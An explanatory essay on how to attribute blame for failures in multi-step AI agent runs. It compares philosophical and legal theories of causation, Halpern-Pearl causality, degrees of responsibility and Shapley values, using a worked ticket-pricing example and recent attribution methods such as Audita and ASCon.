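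Only some parts of an agent run have a logical order. A calculation does, for example, but not a decision to search the web before writing code. Accident models therefore suit long agent runs better than short mathematical solutions, where an evaluator can often identify the first false step without such a model.

The last difference is that an anaesthetist who has given the wrong dose will probably remember it, whereas a model that misreads a booking fee half the time will keep doing so after somebody edits step 3 in one chain. To make the mistake less common, a developer has to train the model further or change the system around it, for example by rewriting its instructions or adding a better check.

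Guo and colleagues saw this happen when engineers used *AgentEval* for four months. They traced 23% of a customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off part of the company policy when the agent looked it up. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by eight percentage points. If the engineers had corrected only the faulty step in each run, the agent would have kept reading the incomplete policy in later runs.

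## Dividing responsibility among several steps

The bug that cut off the company policy was a cause of the customer-service agent's failures. Calling it *the* cause is a stronger claim, because the failures also depended on the agent answering without detecting that its policy was incomplete. Any failure depends on many conditions, and naming only one of them is a choice.

### Why people pick out one cause

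John Stuart Mill thought that singling out one condition as the cause had no philosophical basis. In a passage quoted in *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), he wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". A forest fire, for example, needs oxygen and dry wood as much as it needs lightning. The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them, said he had nothing to add about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people select one cause.

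People do follow patterns when they select a cause, though. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we pick out abnormal conditions and free human choices, and treat everything else as background. They thought this distinction was often a matter of fact rather than legal policy, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support for both principles in experimental psychology.

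In one experiment, people read a story about a receptionist whose pens are for administrative assistants but not for professors. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem, but people agreed that the professor caused it and disagreed that the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit of singling out the person who broke the rule is useful because it directs attention to what ought to change. A student who fails a test after drinking the night before would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it makes more sense to think about drinking less.

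People's expectations also affect the choice. Someone who asks why the ticket model answered 220 instead of 210 is asking about the discount, because a correct discount with the misread fee gives 210. Someone who asks why it answered 220 instead of 196 is asking about the fee. Neither misreading alone explains why the answer was 220 instead of 186.

Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments in which the cause people pick depends on how the causes combine. When an outcome needs two causes together, people usually pick the less common one, such as lightning over dry leaves. When either cause would have been enough, they usually pick the more common one. This second preference may also reflect an interest in prevention. If either of two diseases would have killed a patient who had both, preventing the more common disease will save more people.

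In the ticket chain, either misreading was enough to make the total wrong before the check. The model misreads the fee more often than the discount, so people would probably blame the fee misreading. That would also be useful to a developer, because preventing the fee misreading would raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, while preventing the discount misreading would raise it by 7.5.

The pattern has exceptions. In one experiment, two balls both had to hit a third to push it through a gate. When barriers stopped both balls, people blamed each equally often, regardless of how often each barrier usually stopped its ball.

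Woodward argues that selecting a cause can be objective once someone has specified the goal or the question. If a developer can remove only one of the two misreadings and wants as few wrong answers as possible, removing the misreading of the fee is objectively the better choice. But a goal doesn't always determine a single answer. Perfecting the check and removing both misreadings would each prevent every failure, so a developer would have to compare their costs.

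The step identified as faulty can also depend on the purpose of the attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes predicting what will happen, explaining what did happen and deciding who is responsible. A developer who wants to predict future failures needs to know how often the model misreads fees, but that frequency is irrelevant to whether the model should have noticed this particular mistake.

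### When the "but for" test fails

An investigator has to know which steps were causes before choosing among them. Lawyers often test this by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. Investigators rely on the same test when they search for a decisive step.

The test works when two causes are both necessary. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either is missing there is no fire, so both pass the test. If either would have been enough alone, the fire is overdetermined and neither passes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two huntsmen independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment. The victim would still have died if either one had not fired, so by this test neither huntsman seems to have caused the death.

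The ticket chain combines the two structures:

wrong answer = (wrong discount or wrong fee) and missed check

Only the missed check passes the test, as in the search for a decisive step with the later steps kept. An investigator who relied on the test would conclude that neither misreading caused the wrong answer, although the answer would have been right without both misreadings.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie replied that in such cases the two acts together are the cause. This seems right as a description, but a court has to decide about each huntsman separately. Some legal theorists therefore use the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The wrong discount passes this test because it and the missed check were together enough for a wrong answer, while the missed check alone was not. The fee and the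 missed check pass for the same reason.

Critics object that the NESS test needs reliable generalisations about what is sufficient for what, and that these are rarely available for human decisions. Researchers can look for such generalisations about a language model by running it many times, but they will often find that a set of steps leads to failure only, say, 90% of the time. They then have to decide whether 90% counts as sufficient, which is the same threshold problem that arises for the point of no return.

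### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more precise definition of what caused a particular event. An investigator first writes equations that show how each event depends on the others, such as the one for the ticket chain above. In Halpern's modified version from 2015, something is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
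2. There are some other facts, possibly none, such that if they stay frozen as they actually were, changing the supposed cause removes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

A standard example shows why freezing facts helps. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the "but for" test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, which makes her throw a cause. Nothing we could freeze would make the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

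Earlier versions allowed the other facts to take values they never had, which gave some strange results. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two opposing voters are not causes of the victory. Under the earlier versions, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes those two voters causes, because some of the winner's supporters could have voted for the third candidate. Allowing only actual values avoids this.

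In the ticket chain, the missed check is a cause by itself. The wrong discount and the wrong fee together form one cause, because both have to change for the answer to be right. Halpern calls each of these two errors "part of a cause".

This verdict depends on how the investigator describes the events. Suppose the outcome is described as "the answer was 220" instead of "the answer was wrong". A correct discount would have changed the answer to 210, so the discount is a full cause, and so is the fee.

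The equation above also records only whether each step was right or wrong. If it recorded the amounts, the investigator could replace the discount of 10 euros with one of 44 euros, which is also wrong. The total would be 200 − 44 + 30 = 186, and the discount would count as a full cause because a different mistake could have cancelled out the misread fee. An investigator can prevent this by allowing only correct steps as replacements, but the definition doesn't require that restriction. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of cause is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

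### Degrees of responsibility

Calling something a cause does not show how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 6–5 with one won 11–0. In the close election, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result. In the other, a single voter could have done so only if five more had already switched. They define an event's degree of responsibility as

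1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event makes the difference. Something that is not a cause scores 0. Each winning voter scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

In the ticket chain, the missed check scores 1 because correcting it alone would have been enough to fix the answer. The wrong discount and the wrong fee each score 1/2 because correcting one fixes the answer only if the other is corrected too. Steps 1 and 5 score 0.

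The three scores add up to 2, and the scores in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so they are not shares of the blame. The check does not deserve half of the blame just because its score is half of the total.

Extra faults and extra failed safeguards also affect the scores differently. If the ticket model had made a third independent misreading, each of the three would score only 1/3. But if ten separate checks had all missed the mistakes, each check would still score 1, because any one of them could have corrected the answer. The formula measures how close a step came to deciding the outcome on its own, so a model that makes many mistakes can have a low score for each one.

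There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado based on a game in which group members counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either the "but for" test or a rule based on how far each person's count was from the right number. The distance rule would put most of the responsibility in the ticket chain on the fee, because it is the larger error in euros. The experiment supports the formula as a description of how people judge responsibility, but their way of judging could still be a poor way to explain failures.

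Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The distinction matters when one AI agent gives another false information. If a planning agent had wrongly described the booking fee to the ticket model as per person, the model's misreading would have the same degree of responsibility but much less blame.

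### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) applies these degrees to systems of several agents, including robots. Its method, also called Audita, keeps a signed record of every message between agents, so nobody can alter the evidence undetected. It then excludes any command whose effect never reached the outcome and calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest. To confirm each supposed cause, it changes that cause and runs the system again.

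Du and Chen warn that the degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. They also treat the failure to take a required action as a possible cause, such as a supervisor's failure to order a robot to stop.

The final verdict separates causation from duty by listing what each agent had to do, whether it did so, whether this affected the outcome and how much harm resulted. If the ticket model had been asked to check only its arithmetic, the missed check would still have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the model would not have violated a duty. Chen and colleagues' rule about verifiers combined causation and duty in a single label.

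In one test, three agents solved grade-school math problems and an aggregator combined their answers. Under Du and Chen's analysis, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible for 138 of the 145 failures, so a label that named only the solver would have left out a cause in nearly every case. But this result depends partly on the duties the researchers assigned. If an aggregator is supposed to prevent mistakes, it counts as a cause of almost every mistake it should have prevented, just as the ticket model's check does.

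The choice of duties also strongly affects who is at fault. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

Audita named no faulty agent in any of 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models acting as judges named one every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". This suggests that some judges will name a single faulty agent even when there is none.

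Audita's perfect scores on a set of simulated accidents show that it implements its theory of responsibility, but not that the theory is right, because Du and Chen used the same theory to calculate the correct answers. Audita also needs systems that can run again under the same conditions. On the fixed logs in Who&When, a reduced version found the labelled step 32.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% to 33.7% for ordinary judges using the same model.

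### Shapley values

People who want shares that add up can use the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. It imagines adding the contributors one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of contributors that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of contributors in it, and v(S) is the result when only those contributors are present. The sum covers every such set, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the contributors in S come before i.

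*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make this rule attractive. Contributors who play the same role get the same amount, contributors who make no difference get nothing, and the amounts add up to the whole result.

For a failed chain, Shah takes v(S) to be the chance of failure when the steps in S stay as they were and the model generates the others again. In the ticket chain, only steps 2, 3 and 4 can make a difference. Keeping step 3 means that the model misreads the fee again, even if the running total has changed, and keeping step 4 means that it approves whatever total it gets. With all three generated again, the chance of at least one misreading is 0.6 and the chance that the check misses it is 0.75, so the model fails with probability 0.45. The other values follow in the same way:

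| Steps kept as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| 2, the discount | 0.75 |
| 3, the fee | 0.75 |
| 4, the missed check | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |

The three steps therefore have to account for an increase of 0.55. There are six orders in which to add them:

| Order | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 | Added by step 4 |
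|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.217 |

The values in the first row are the same size as the credits based on the chance of success. Those credits favoured the fee because the discount came first. Averaging over all orders removes this advantage. The discount and the fee each get about 30% of the increase, and the missed check gets about 39%.

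Shah tested the method on an artificial system that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

The total of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when generated again. If one faulty step stays in place, generating the other again lowers the chance of failure by 0.70. Adding the reductions for both steps gives 1.40, which exceeds 0.91 because the sum counts the same failure twice. The Shapley value avoids this double counting. However, Shah reports a test only for faults that are jointly necessary, not for overdetermined faults like the two ticket misreadings.

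### What the shares cost and what they depend on

Three steps require eight estimates of the chance of failure, and each extra step doubles the number. A 36-step run would require about 69 billion. Shah therefore samples random orders instead of trying them all. Even so, analysing one 36-step failure with 100 orders and 24 rollouts for each added step would take about 86,000 rollouts. That is more than five times as many as Shen and colleagues ran for all 47 of their failures.

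Keeping a late step while regenerating earlier ones can also make little sense. If an agent clicked a link at step 7, and a new version of step 5 takes it to a different page, the link may not exist there. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent's contribution depends on where its message appears and how later agents use it, so knowing which agents took part doesn't fully determine the result. Each rerun can also change what later agents read and how they respond.

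One proposed method analyzes a single run instead of trying every set of agents. A language model identifies which earlier statements support each scored part of the final output, and the method calculates Shapley values from those connections. With three agents answering medical questions, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every set, and the two approaches ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.814. But the method measures how much each agent contributed to the output's content, and the researchers found cases where an agent contributed little but could still do a lot of damage by failing. The method might therefore overlook a missed check, which adds nothing to the answer.

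A more basic problem is that Shapley values depend on what replaces a step that is not kept. Yang, Mallick and colleagues mention several possibilities for an absent agent, including doing nothing and handing its turns to a fixed reference model. In the ticket chain, the choice changes the result completely:

| What replaces steps that are not kept | Total to divide | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
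| New steps from the same model | 0.55 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.217 |
| Correct steps | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| New discount and fee steps, but no check | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The missed check gets 39% of the total in the first row, 67% in the second and nothing in the third, where a missed check and no check lead to the same answer. Each row satisfies the rules that make Shapley values fair, so an investigator can't use those rules to choose between the rows. The first row suits an investigator who wants to know how this chain differed from the model's usual behaviour, and the second suits one who wants to compare the chain with a perfect solution.

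Even with an agreed replacement, the shares don't show what to repair. The discount and the fee have equal values in every row because either misreading alone was enough to make this answer wrong. But preventing the fee error would improve the model much more. A developer needs to know how often each mistake occurs and how hard it would be to prevent, which the shares don't measure.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose using Shapley values only for successful runs. For failed runs, they propose finding the first error and then rewarding later attempts to repair it. One reason may be that they give every failed run a score of zero, which leaves no score to divide. They have not yet tested either method in experiments.

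### A ranked set of faulty steps

An evaluator could instead report every step that contributed to the failure, ranked by importance. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct diagnosis of a failed run in roughly this way, as a set of faulty agents with the faulty steps and kinds of failure for each. Its method estimates the probability that each step was faulty separately from the others. However, its main test counts only one responsible agent and one key step as correct, so identifying a second fault doesn't raise the score. ASCon finds the key step 63.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method.

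For the ticket chain, the set of responsible steps is easier to justify than any ranking of them. The NESS test, Halpern's definition, the degrees of responsibility and the Shapley values based on new steps from the same model all include steps 2, 3 and 4 and exclude steps 1 and 5. The degrees and the Shapley values rank the missed check first and leave the two misreadings tied, but ranking by the size of the error in euros puts the fee first, and ranking by when the mistakes occurred puts the discount first. Anyone who ranks the steps therefore needs to state what the ranking measures.

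A set of steps can also become too long to be useful if it includes every step that merely repeats an earlier mistake. It may then cover most of the run, as happened with the search questions that Fan and colleagues labelled. Experts may also disagree about which steps belong in the set. Ranking steps by how many experts marked them, as in MP-Bench, shows where the experts agree, but a step they all consider clumsy may have had no effect on the outcome.

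Halpern's definition suggests a more useful format, which is to list the smallest sets of corrections that would each have saved the run. The ticket chain has two:

- correct the check in step 4
- correct both the discount in step 2 and the fee in step 3

This list shows that the two misreadings have to be corrected together, which neither a single label nor a ranking can show. Researchers can also test the list by correcting both misreadings and letting the model continue, which should produce the right answer. The answer should be wrong again if they put either misreading back and still leave out the check.

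These sets are hard to find in a long run. Du and Chen could analyse about eight possible causes in one second, and the time doubled with each one they added. At that rate, 18 causes would take about 17 minutes and 36 would take more than eight years. An evaluator would first have to reduce a long run to a short list of possible causes, probably using an automated judge, and any cause the judge overlooked would be missing from the result.
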